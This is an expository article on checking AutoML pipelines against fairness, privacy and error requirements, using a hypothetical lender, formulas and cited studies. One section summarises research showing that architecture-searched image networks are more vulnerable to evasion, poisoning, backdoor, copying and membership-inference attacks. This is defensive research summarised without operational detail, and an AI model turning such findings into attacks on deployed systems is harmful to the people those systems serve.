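# Verifying automated machine learning against safety, privacy and fairness requirements

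## What automated machine learning does and what people still decide

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that searches for the best steps, model and settings for a machine-learning pipeline. A pipeline cleans the raw data, selects the columns worth using (the features), fits a model, and applies a threshold that turns the model's output into a decision. Many data scientists still make these choices by hand. An AutoML system tries hundreds of pipelines without anyone inspecting them and returns the one with the best score. People may also require the pipeline to treat groups alike, keep personal records private or never fail badly, but an ordinary search doesn't measure any of these.

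A hypothetical lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It has 40,000 past applications and knows how each loan ended. It randomly assigns 24,000 of them to training, 8,000 to validation and 8,000 to calibration. The search compares its candidates on the validation data. The lender keeps the calibration data out of the search and uses them only to test its results. A tenth of the applicants belong to a minority group, so the validation and calibration sets each contain about 800 minority applicants. The search tries 200 configurations, each a complete set of pipeline choices and settings, and returns one pipeline, called the selected pipeline. The lender requires this pipeline to be wrong about at most 20% of applicants overall and at most 20% in each group. Without the group limit, a pipeline could be wrong about 17% of the majority and 47% of the minority and still meet the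 overall limit.

### The search loop

Training fits a model's parameters to data, such as the weights that a logistic regression gives to income and debt. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or program must choose before training starts, such as the depth of a decision tree or the strength of a penalty on large weights. The training algorithm cannot sensibly choose that penalty itself. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm that minimised its penalised training error over both the weights and the penalty would pick the weakest penalty available, whatever the data. The penalty exists to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely, so its strength has to be chosen using other data.

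These settings matter a good deal. Franceschi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. A search over seven hyperparameters, four of which controlled how text was turned into features, brought plain logistic regression to 91.56% accuracy. The best neural network in the comparison reached 92.22%.

An AutoML system therefore runs two nested procedures. The inner one trains a model. The outer one, which Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, wrote down as a short algorithm, goes round and round:

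1. Propose a configuration from the search space, the set of all configurations that the search may try.
2. Train it on the training data.
3. Score it on the validation data. The score is the objective, the number that the search tries to improve.
4. Add the configuration and its score to the history, and use the history to make the next proposal.
5. When the time or the number of trials runs out, return the configuration with the best score.

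The same paper named the problem that this loop tries to solve: combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH. In symbols, the search looks for

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of available algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of possible hyperparameter values for the $j$-th algorithm, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on validation data after training on training data, averaged over $k$ ways of splitting the data. The lender uses a single split, so $k = 1$. Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, which determines which of the others apply. For example, tree depth matters only if the chosen algorithm is a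 decision tree. Their system covered 39 classification methods and several ways of selecting features.

The search ranks configurations only by $\mathcal{L}$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate, two configurations with equal error rank equally, even if one makes most of its mistakes on the minority. Someone has to include any other requirements in the objective or add them as constraints, as in constrained Bayesian optimisation.

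Practice in 2026 still follows this scheme. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) tuned models on 45 datasets, running 200 trials on each small or medium dataset. Each trial trained one configuration and scored it on validation data, and only the best configuration was evaluated on a held-out test set. The new element was a language-model agent that wrote part of the search space in advance, without seeing the data. It wrote alternative code for preprocessing, training and other steps, and ordinary search software then chose among the alternatives. Agents can also run the whole search.

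The held-out test is needed because of the selection effect. Since the search picks the configuration with the best of 200 scores, that score tends to overstate how well the configuration performs. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a single search loop that overfits the data it is scored on within 60 seconds. The lender's calibration data protect it from this effect as long as nobody uses them to choose a configuration.

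### Ways of choosing the next configuration

Random search draws each configuration independently from a fixed distribution, ignoring earlier results. It can still work well when only a few hyperparameters matter. If a fraction $p$ of the search space is good, the chance that at least one of $K$ draws is good is $1 - (1 - p)^K$. Franceschi and colleagues consider a case in which each hyperparameter that matters must fall in the correct half of its range. With three such hyperparameters, $p$ is one eighth, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of success, however many irrelevant hyperparameters there are. By the same formula, the lender's 200 draws would give a 96% chance of success with six such hyperparameters and a 79% chance with seven.

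Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of the configurations already tried. The model predicts the loss $c$ of untried configurations, with an uncertainty, and the method uses these predictions to choose which one to try next. A common measure for ranking them is expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(c_{\min} - c,\, 0)]$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest loss so far. A configuration can score well because its predicted loss is low or because the prediction is very uncertain. Because the model can be wrong, one of the two methods in *Auto-WEKA* picks every second configuration at random.

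Early stopping of weak configurations saves computing time. The search trains many configurations briefly, drops those that do poorly, and uses the time saved to train the rest for longer. The records therefore contain only provisional scores for most of the dropped configurations.

Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the structure of a neural network, choosing how many layers to use, what kind they are and how they connect. Some methods search for a small block and repeat it to build the network. Others replace the discrete choices with continuous ones so that the search can use gradients.

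Since about 2025, tabular foundation models have become a rival to this process for data in tables. Such a model is trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. It reads the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the unlabelled ones in a single pass, with no training or tuning on that table. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026), which presents one family of these models, reports that the strongest tabular foundation models now rank well ahead of tuned and combined decision trees on two broad benchmarks. *Beyond IID* (2026), published some months earlier, found such models competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but behind on larger tables and on tasks where the model must predict for groups absent from its training data, such as a new hospital.

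A lender with 40,000 rows of data should try a foundation model, but automated search is still useful. Sergazinov and colleagues gained about 0.5% on average by searching over the preprocessing and inference steps around a foundation model. In their main comparison, the best results came from AutoGluon, an AutoML system that combines many models, including foundation models. The foundation model becomes one more option in the search, and the lender's requirements for the selected pipeline stay the same.

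### Two black boxes

In AutoML, both the model and the search that produced it are hard to interpret. A model that combines several hundred trees gives an application a score, but no reason that a refused applicant could follow. The search returns one pipeline without showing why it chose that one over the other 199. *Position* (Lindauer, Karl and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate levels of interpretability that matter to different people. A domain expert may care mostly about the model, while a practitioner also wants to know why the system chose it.

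Most of the available tools address the model. They credit each feature with a share of a prediction, for instance, or find the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, reviewed earlier surveys of the field and found that the majority concentrate on explaining predictions and pass over the set-up of the analysis and the learning process. (The lead author works for an AutoML company, which has an interest in that gap.)

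As Lindauer and colleagues note, AutoML systems typically collect a lot of data on how different configurations performed. They rarely record why one configuration did better than another. Suppose the lender's log shows an error of 17.9% for configuration 137 and 18.1% for configuration 52, and shows that configuration 137 filled in missing incomes with the average income. Nobody can tell whether that step produced the gain until someone runs the two versions with nothing else changed. The log also covers the possible configurations unevenly, because a search spends most of its trials in regions that already look good. Hyperparameters also interact, which is why, according to *HyperSHAP* (2025), it remains difficult even after tuning to understand why the best configuration beats the others. That paper uses a method from game theory to divide the credit among hyperparameters.

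A newer idea is to have the search produce explanations for its choices. *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (2026) trains a language model to write out its reasoning as it picks the next configuration. The training rewards the model for picking the best candidate and following the required format. Neither reward tests whether the written reasons led to the choice, so an auditor should treat them as a starting point for further investigation.

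A refused applicant can learn from an explanation of the lender's model which entries counted against the application. But an auditor needs the records of the search to find out whether thirty other configurations made as few errors with a smaller gap between the groups.

### What people still decide

In its basic form, an AutoML system takes a dataset and an evaluation metric and returns a pipeline. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) places AutoML in the modelling stage, one of five in a machine-learning project, and leaves the stages before and after it to people. People decide on the data, the target, the objective, the search space and whether to accept the result.

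People make important choices about the data before the search begins. The lender's file contains only people who got a loan, since nobody knows whether those it refused would have repaid. People also choose how to split the file for training and testing. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same table of transactions. One looks for past fraud and can test on a random sample. The other wants to stop future fraud and must test on later transactions, because a random split would make the model look better than it is. The lender is closer to the second case, so its random split is sound only if future applicants resemble past ones.

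The target is the column the pipeline learns to predict, and it is often a stand-in for what people want to know. Weerts and colleagues mention risk assessments for reoffending that are trained on arrest records, which cover only part of all crime and may reflect biased policing. An automated search cannot detect this mismatch from the table alone. For the lender, "repaid in full" and "never missed a payment" are different targets, and models trained on them may rank the same applicants differently.

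The objective needs similar care. Paterakis and colleagues find no widely accepted guidelines for choosing a metric, and warn against using plain accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. If three quarters of the lender's applicants repay, a pipeline that approves everyone is 75% accurate but doesn't distinguish applicants who will repay from those who won't.

People also choose the search space. They can restrict it to pipelines that experts can read, but this may exclude some accurate ones. Small technical steps can matter too. In *AutoML in Heavily Constrained Applications*, Neutatz, Lindauer and Abedjan (2023) cite evidence that filling gaps in the data with the average value introduces bias, and conclude that a search under fairness constraints should leave that step out.

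Finally, acceptance means deciding which requirements the selected pipeline must meet and whether it meets them. When Neutatz and colleagues wrote, the leading AutoML systems had no built-in support for limits on the finished pipeline. Lindauer and colleagues stress that practitioners also often do not know all their constraints in advance and discover them only when they see results. For example, a lender may realise that it cares how errors affect young applicants only after seeing the errors broken down by age.

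### Three kinds of requirement

A requirement describes in words what people demand of the deployed system, and a constraint is that requirement turned into a measured quantity with a limit. How to turn one into the other depends on the kind of requirement.

Group fairness compares statistics between groups. Write $R = 1$ if the pipeline approves an application, $Y = 1$ if the applicant in fact repays, and $A$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates in every group $a$:

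$$P(R = 1 \mid A = a) = P(R = 1)$$

Equalized odds asks for equal approval rates among those who repay, and also among those who do not:

$$P(R = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(R = 1 \mid Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Equal opportunity keeps only the half that concerns people who repay:

$$P(R = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = a) = P(R = 1 \mid Y = 1)$$

Groups' rates are almost never exactly equal in real data, so a fairness constraint limits the gap between them, for example to five percentage points. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all differ from the lender's own limit of 20% error per group. Suppose that three quarters of each group would repay and that the pipeline errs on exactly 20% of each. Suppose also that all 160 errors among 800 minority applicants are refusals of people who would have repaid, while all 1,440 errors among 7,200 majority applicants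 are approvals of people who default. The pipeline meets the lender's limit, but it approves 55% of the minority and 95% of the majority, a gap of 40 points in demographic parity. Of those who would repay, it approves 73% in the minority and everyone in the majority, so it misses equal opportunity by 27 points. Of those who would default, it approves nobody in the minority and 80% in the majority, so it misses equalized odds, which also compares this rate, by 80 points.

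Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs. A randomised algorithm $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta) if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

If $M$ is the training procedure, its output is the trained model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, adding or removing one applicant can make any given model at most about 1.11 times as likely, so someone who studies the model learns very little about whether that applicant was in the data. With $\varepsilon = 5$ the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is almost empty. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the bound.

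A safety requirement, in the sense used here, is a bound on error. It can concern the average over the population $P$ that the pipeline $h$ serves,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\left[\ell(h(x), y)\right] \le \alpha$$

or the worst case over a set $S$ of inputs,

$$\max_{x \in S}\ \ell_{\text{worst}}(h, x) \le \beta$$

For the lender's overall limit, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and $\alpha$ is 0.20. This loss would not work in a worst-case bound, because two applicants with identical entries can have different outcomes, and no pipeline can be right about both. Worst-case requirements therefore use a quantity that can be determined for every input, such as the largest drop in an applicant's score when income rises and everything else stays the same. Setting $\beta = 0$ requires that such a rise in income never lower the score.

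These formulas describe different objects. Group fairness and average error are properties of predictions on a population, so a random sample such as the calibration data can estimate both. A worst-case bound is a property of the pipeline's behaviour on a set of inputs. One bad case in a sample can refute the bound, but a sample cannot prove it, because a bad case may lie outside the sample. Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm. Neutatz and colleagues list it among constraints on the final pipeline, which is convenient but loose, because a private and a non-private procedure can produce the same model, and no test of the model alone can determine which one produced it. If the lender opens branches in a new region, its fairness gaps and average error may change even with the same pipeline. The $\varepsilon$ of the training run does not change, and a proven worst-case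 bound still holds provided the new applications fall within $S$.

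## Why a pipeline can pass its tests and cause harm once deployed

The lender can use its calibration data to check whether the selected pipeline stays within its error limits for people like past applicants, but not to detect problems involving a trait it never thought to measure or applicants unlike those in the data. An automated search increases this risk because it compares hundreds of pipelines on a single score and may return any of the many that score well. Correcting the score for the selection effect doesn't solve this problem.

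### A search can favour a trait that nobody measured

The most detailed evidence comes from neural architecture search. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks found by such a search are easier to attack than hand-designed ones. They compared networks from ten search methods, one of which drew architectures at random, with seven hand-designed networks. They trained all 17 with the same settings on each of three sets of small photographs (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and a 60-class subset of ImageNet). On CIFAR10, the searched networks classified about 96.7% to 97.2% of test images correctly and the hand-designed ones about 95.1% to 96.8%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked a searched network.

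The main test was an evasion attack. The attacker knows the network and changes an image's pixels very slightly, step by step, until the network assigns the class that the attacker wants. On CIFAR10 this worked against the searched networks more than 90% of the time when the attacker aimed for the network's second choice, and more than 75% of the time when the attacker aimed for the class it considered least likely. The hand-designed networks held out more often. The searched networks also shared their weaknesses. Of 1,000 images, more than 300 yielded successful attacks on seven searched networks, while fewer than ten did so for seven hand-designed ones. (That contrast is somewhat unfair, since there were ten searched networks and only seven of the others.)

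Four other attacks mostly pointed the same way:

- **Poisoning.** When the attacker gave random labels to 20% of the CIFAR100 training images, the searched networks lost 4 points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones.
- **Backdoors.** The attacker alters a network so that a small pattern in an image triggers a chosen answer. On CIFAR10 the trigger worked almost every time on most searched networks and cost them less than 3% of their normal accuracy.
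- **Copying.** An attacker who could only send queries to a searched network could build a closer imitation of it.
- **Membership inference.** The attacker guesses whether an image was in the training data. On CIFAR100 the average attack score was more than 0.05 higher for the searched networks, while for the hand-designed ones it was close to 0.5, the score of a random guess.

The search methods in the last result had no privacy objective, and the networks they selected leaked more information about the training data.

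Pang and colleagues trace the weakness to the way these methods save time. Fully training every candidate would take too long, so a search often scores candidates early. DARTS, a widely used method that searches with gradients, takes a single training step where the exact calculation would require full training. Early scoring favors networks that learn fast. Networks learn fast when their loss is smooth, so that the gradient remains a good guide over a longer distance, and when their gradient variance is low, meaning that different training examples push the weights in similar directions. Before training, this variance was more than a hundred times smaller in the searched networks. But attackers also use gradients to find which pixels to change, and the same two properties make those gradients more useful.

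The fast learners also tended to have wide, shallow building blocks with many skip connections, which pass a signal on unchanged. This suggested two possible remedies, making the blocks deeper and replacing skip connections with ordinary operations. The table gives the results for DARTS on CIFAR10.

| Version of DARTS | Evasion success, second choice | Evasion success, least likely class | Backdoor success | Membership score |
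|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 0.562 |
| Deeper blocks | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 0.534 |
| Skip connections replaced | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 0.531 |
| Both | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 0.527 |

The remedies helped, though an attack that works 82% of the time is still a serious problem. They also had drawbacks. Scoring candidates later slows the search, deeper networks are harder to fit even to clean data, and both changes left DARTS more vulnerable to poisoning. Training the finished networks on attacked images, a standard defence, brought some searched networks level with the hand-designed ones but left others behind.

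*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) confirmed part of this in a similar comparison at about the same time. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, hand-designed networks kept 20% to 26% accuracy and searched networks kept 3% to 11%. Under a weak attack that changes the image in a single step, most of the searched networks did better than all the hand-designed ones. A developer who ran only the weak test would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The results on the full ImageNet data are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The best hand-designed network beat every searched one in the main comparison, but two older hand-designed networks did worse than all of them. The most robust network of all was an EfficientNet, one of a family made by enlarging a searched network according to a fixed rule.

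Devaguptapu and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from the search itself or from the options available to it. Under the strong attack, architectures drawn at random from DARTS's options kept 14.5% accuracy on average, compared with 7.1% for the one DARTS chose. The random architectures varied a lot, and there were only four runs, but the result fits the explanation that the search tends to choose weak networks.

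In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked every distinct architecture in one search space, so they could compare the networks a search found with the best available. Searching for ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 returned networks that averaged 94.7% on clean images and 41.2% under a multi-step attack, while the best network in the space scored 58.9% under that attack. Searching instead for accuracy under a simple one-step attack raised the 41.2% to 48.3% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points. Under a more adaptive attack the gain was smaller, from 18.7% to 23.2%, while the best network scored 54.0%. Selecting for robustness to one attack therefore gave only partial protection against a closely related one.

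*Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024) later tested a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data that guide the search to try to make it pick a poor architecture. DARTS was robust to this attack. This doesn't contradict Pang and colleagues, who corrupted the data used to train the chosen network. Other researchers have tried to repair the search. For example, *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) adds a term to the objective that balances accuracy against robustness.

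All these experiments used image networks, so they don't show that a search over loan data favours anything harmful. But if the lender's search drops weak configurations early, it too favours those that learn fast. The lender could check for side effects by training a random sample of the dropped configurations in full and comparing their error gaps between groups with those of the configurations the search kept.

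### Pipelines with equal scores can behave differently

Even a search that favours no particular trait has to choose among pipelines that score equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same error on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on new inputs, because the procedure picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

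Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people $I$ changes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $S$ of the $N$ people are still susceptible, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission, and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. For example, $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ days and $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days both give growth of 0.2 a day, and both fit the early data equally well. By the standard formula for the peak, the first pair implies that about 5% of the population will be infected at once and the second about 30%. No test on more early data can tell which forecast is right.

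D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real systems. They trained several copies of a model, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed that sets the starting weights. After checking that the copies scored about equally on ordinary test data, they ran stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour. A stress test can compare results between groups of people, change the source of the data, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes.

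Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

In medical imaging, the team trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more between copies on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set, and sampling noise is an unlikely explanation ($p = 0.007$). Two of the copies gave equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. Among ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy varied unusually for one of the four skin types tested ($p = 0.03$). This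 is weak evidence, since four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 11% of the time by chance.

In a language task, the team built 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human judgements, at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between each model's links between occupations and gender and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The ordinary test did not show that some of these models relied on gender far more than others.

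The genetics experiment is closest to what an AutoML system does, because it varied a feature-selection step. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that analysts keep only one from each cluster. The team built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants, and trained them on mostly British participants. The models did about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied widely on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. This variation appeared even though the models were linear, and an automated search makes this kind of choice many times.

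In these failures, some of the equally accurate models cope with a change in the population and others don't, whereas ordinary distribution shift can degrade every model alike. A search that measures the behaviour the tests miss could therefore find a better pipeline, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

### Conflicting decisions about the same person

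The choice between equally accurate pipelines also affects people whom the test data represent perfectly well. Recent work calls this predictive multiplicity. It starts from the Rashomon set $R$, which contains every model that scores within a chosen tolerance of a reference model $h_0$, normally the one that the search returned. Two measures describe how far these models disagree about $n$ people:

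$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in R} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in R} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one near-equal pipeline would decide differently from the selected one. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the lender switched to any single near-equal pipeline. Suppose two of the lender's other pipelines score almost as well as the selected one. One reverses 400 of the 8,000 validation decisions and the other reverses 480, with 100 applicants in both groups. The discrepancy is 480 out of 8,000, or 6%. The ambiguity is 780 out of 8,000, or 9.75%, and the decisions for those 780 applicants depend on which pipeline scored slightly higher.

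*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to two AutoML systems, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. AutoGluon produced more near-equal models, but their predictions mostly agreed. The predictions of H2O's models differed more at every tolerance. H2O's models also differed more in which features mattered, so a lender could choose the model with the best-looking explanation and lose little or no accuracy. A refused applicant might then be told that debt was the reason, when a similarly accurate model would have led to a different explanation.

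The comparison between the two systems needs some caution because the researchers capped H2O at 20 models, after it ran out of memory with more, and had to calculate feature importance differently for some of them. These details matter less to the wider finding that automated searches return models with alternatives that perform almost as well but would treat some people differently. Woźnica and colleagues know of no AutoML framework that shows its users when such alternatives exist.

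The lender would probably underestimate the problem from its search log. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) finds that conflicting predictions come from both model choices and variation in the data, and that a realistic Rashomon set must include both. The lender trained all 200 configurations on the same 24,000 applications, so to see the effect of the data, it would have to retrain its best configurations on resamples of those applications.

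*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to reduce disagreement among models with nearly equal accuracy: correcting examples that no good model can get right, using validation data to repair biased predictions near a given case, and reconciling pairs of models that conflict near that case. The methods reduced disagreement on several datasets while keeping accuracy competitive. However, models that agree can still be wrong, and if they all make the same mistake about a group that barely appears in the validation data, these methods have little data with which to correct it.

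### Harmless steps can do harm together

Problems can come from combinations of small steps as well as from whole models, and missing data are a common source. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) notes that many machine-learning libraries delete or replace missing values by default, and that either choice can bias the sample and affect fairness. Neutatz and colleagues cite evidence from Schelter and colleagues against filling gaps with the average. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) warns that randomly discarding examples to balance the outcomes may also have undesired effects on fairness. *FairPrep* (2019) provides a framework for testing how choices in data cleaning, feature scaling and tuning affect the outcome, because most research on fairness had concentrated on the model itself.

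The effect of one step can depend on the others. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) tested three operations: removing maliciously planted examples, removing duplicates, and adjusting the data to reduce bias. On one dataset, the same three operations gave a less fair result when the bias adjustment came first than when it came last. The two kinds of cleaning changed the data that the bias adjustment depended on, so the adjustment had to come after them.

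Two reasonable steps can combine badly. Suppose that income is missing for 5% of the lender's majority applicants and 40% of its minority applicants. Most applicants with no recorded income are self-employed, with higher incomes and larger debts than average. The pipeline can fill the gaps with the average income or estimate each missing income from occupation and rent. It also adds a column flagging the applications in which income was missing. A feature-selection step then tests each column separately and drops those that don't predict repayment.

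This step drops the flag because it does not predict repayment on its own. Three quarters of the applicants with missing incomes repay, the same share as among everyone else. But the model needs the flag to identify which values in the income column are unreliable. Without it, a self-employed applicant appears to have large debts on an average income, and the pipeline rejects many such applicants who would have repaid.

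Assume that the pipeline is wrong about 15% of applicants with a recorded income. For those without one, assume that it is wrong about 20% if it keeps the flag, 22.5% if it drops the flag but estimates incomes, and 45% if it drops the flag and fills in the average. Among the 8,000 validation applicants, the error rates are then:

| How the pipeline fills gaps | Flag | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
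|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Kept | 15.3% | 17.0% | 15.4% |
| Average | Kept | 15.3% | 17.0% | 15.4% |
| Estimate | Dropped | 15.4% | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Average | Dropped | 16.5% | 27.0% | 17.6% |

Filling in the average makes no difference if the pipeline keeps the flag. Dropping the flag raises the minority's error by one point if the pipeline estimates the missing incomes instead. Doing both raises it by ten points, yet the overall error still meets the 20% limit. A search that tried all four versions would show that using both steps is worse overall. But the search might never try the other versions, for example if the software always applies the feature-selection step.

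The lender would catch this failure by measuring error in each group, as its own requirement specifies. But it might still miss the people most affected, applicants with no recorded income. The error for these applicants is 45% in both groups, and the lender may have no reason to check them separately until someone examines the missing values.

### Why inspection does not scale

Suppose a pipeline has six steps with five options each, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible pipelines. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 2,600 hours to inspect them all. There are only 375 pairs of options from different steps, because there are 15 ways to choose two steps and 25 combinations for each. A tester can cover every pair exactly once with 25 well-chosen pipelines, since each pipeline contains 15 pairs.

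Including a pair in one pipeline isn't enough to show what it does, though. If that pipeline treats the minority badly, any of its 15 pairs could be responsible, or a single step, or a combination of three. To separate these explanations, the tester needs at least as many pipelines as there are unknown effects. There is one overall average, four effects for each step (comparing each other option with a baseline), and 16 for each pair of steps. That makes 1 + 24 + 240 = 265. The numbers grow quickly as more steps interact:

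| Steps interacting | Combinations of options | Minimum pipelines to estimate all effects up to this size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 265 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 1,545 |
| 4 | 9,375 | 5,385 |
| 5 | 18,750 | 11,529 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 15,625 |

The lender's 200 trials are too few to test even the pairs, and an ordinary search doesn't spread its trials evenly. A separate experiment with a few hundred pipelines could test the pairs, but larger combinations soon become impractical to test, partly because of noise. With the usual 5% threshold, tests of 375 harmless pairs would produce about 19 false alarms, and tests of 2,500 harmless triples about 125. Real search spaces also contain continuous settings, such as learning rates, so these counts are too low.

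Exhaustive testing is possible in special cases, such as the search space that Jung and colleagues tested. Each architecture in it has six connections, with five possible operations for each connection. Only 6,466 of the 15,625 architectures were distinct, and other researchers had already trained them all, so the team could run its attacks on every one for each of three datasets. A lender would have to train every pipeline first. It would also have to know what to measure, since testing every pipeline for overall error would not reveal a problem confined to one group.

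### Evidence from deployed systems

The experiments above used benchmarks, stored medical and genetic data, and simulations, and none traced a documented harm to an AutoML system in use. Weerts and colleagues list real harms from machine learning, including face recognition that failed disproportionately for darker-skinned women and a system that underestimated the healthcare needs of black patients, but they don't attribute either to an automated search. How often these mechanisms harm people in practice is therefore unknown. Tracing such a harm would be difficult because an investigator would have to show that the search caused it, rather than the data or the choice of target. Few organisations are likely to keep the records needed to show this.

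Weerts and colleagues warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A team may examine a pipeline less carefully if software recommended it than if the team built it. The team may also learn less about its data, and so miss leakage, where training uses information that won't be available when the pipeline makes a prediction. In the worked example, an analyst filling in the missing incomes by hand could have noticed that 47% of them belonged to a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants.

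## Building constraints into the search

The lender can prevent some of these failures by building its limits into the search. It can remove options before the search starts, change the score, or ask for several pipelines instead of one. It can also have the search learn, trial by trial, which configurations are likely to meet the limits.

### Removing options from the search space

Neutatz and colleagues distinguish known constraints, which software can check before it trains a configuration, from unknown ones, which it can check only afterwards. A limit on the number of features and a rule that every model must come from a differentially private training algorithm are both known constraints. The lender's 20% limit on minority error is unknown, because the software must train a configuration to measure its error.

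A search handles a known constraint by skipping every configuration that violates it. This takes almost no computing time and guarantees that every pipeline the search returns meets the constraint, provided that the check covers the whole pipeline, including preprocessing. If the lender requires that a rise in income never lower an applicant's score, it can restrict the search to models whose scores never fall as the income column rises. But if a preprocessing step adds a debt-to-income ratio, a rise in income also lowers that ratio, so the model's scores must never fall as the ratio falls either.

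People sometimes remove an option from the search, such as filling in missing values with the average, because they expect it to cause violations. This can exclude acceptable pipelines. In the lender's case, filling in the average did no harm as long as the pipeline kept the flag for missing incomes. Removing an option can also fail to prevent violations. A model that never sees the applicant's group can still make more errors on the minority, for instance because postcodes carry much of the same information.

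In declarative feature selection, the user states the constraints and software looks for a set of features that satisfies them. A dataset with 30 columns has about a billion possible sets. If the constraints concern error or fairness, the software must train a model to check each set it tries, so it needs search methods that handle unknown constraints, which can't be checked before training.

### Penalising violations

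The simplest way to handle an unknown constraint is to change the objective. Write $f(x)$ for the overall error of configuration $x$, $g(x)$ for its minority error and $\alpha$ for the 20% limit. The search could minimise

$$f(x) + w\,\max(0,\ g(x) - \alpha)$$

where the weight $w$ sets the price of each percentage point above the limit. Suppose the lender's search has found three good configurations:

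| Configuration | Overall error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15.5% | 24% |
| 88 | 17.0% | 19% |
| 140 | 18.0% | 14% |

The lender wants configuration 88, which has the lowest overall error of those within the limit. With $w = 0.2$, the search picks configuration 31, which scores 15.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 16.3 but breaks the limit. It picks configuration 88 only if $w$ is above 0.375, and the lender can't know that number before seeing the configurations. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2019) warn in *An ADMM Based Framework for AutoML Pipeline Configuration* that penalty methods are very sensitive to the choice of penalty and don't guarantee a pipeline that meets the constraints.

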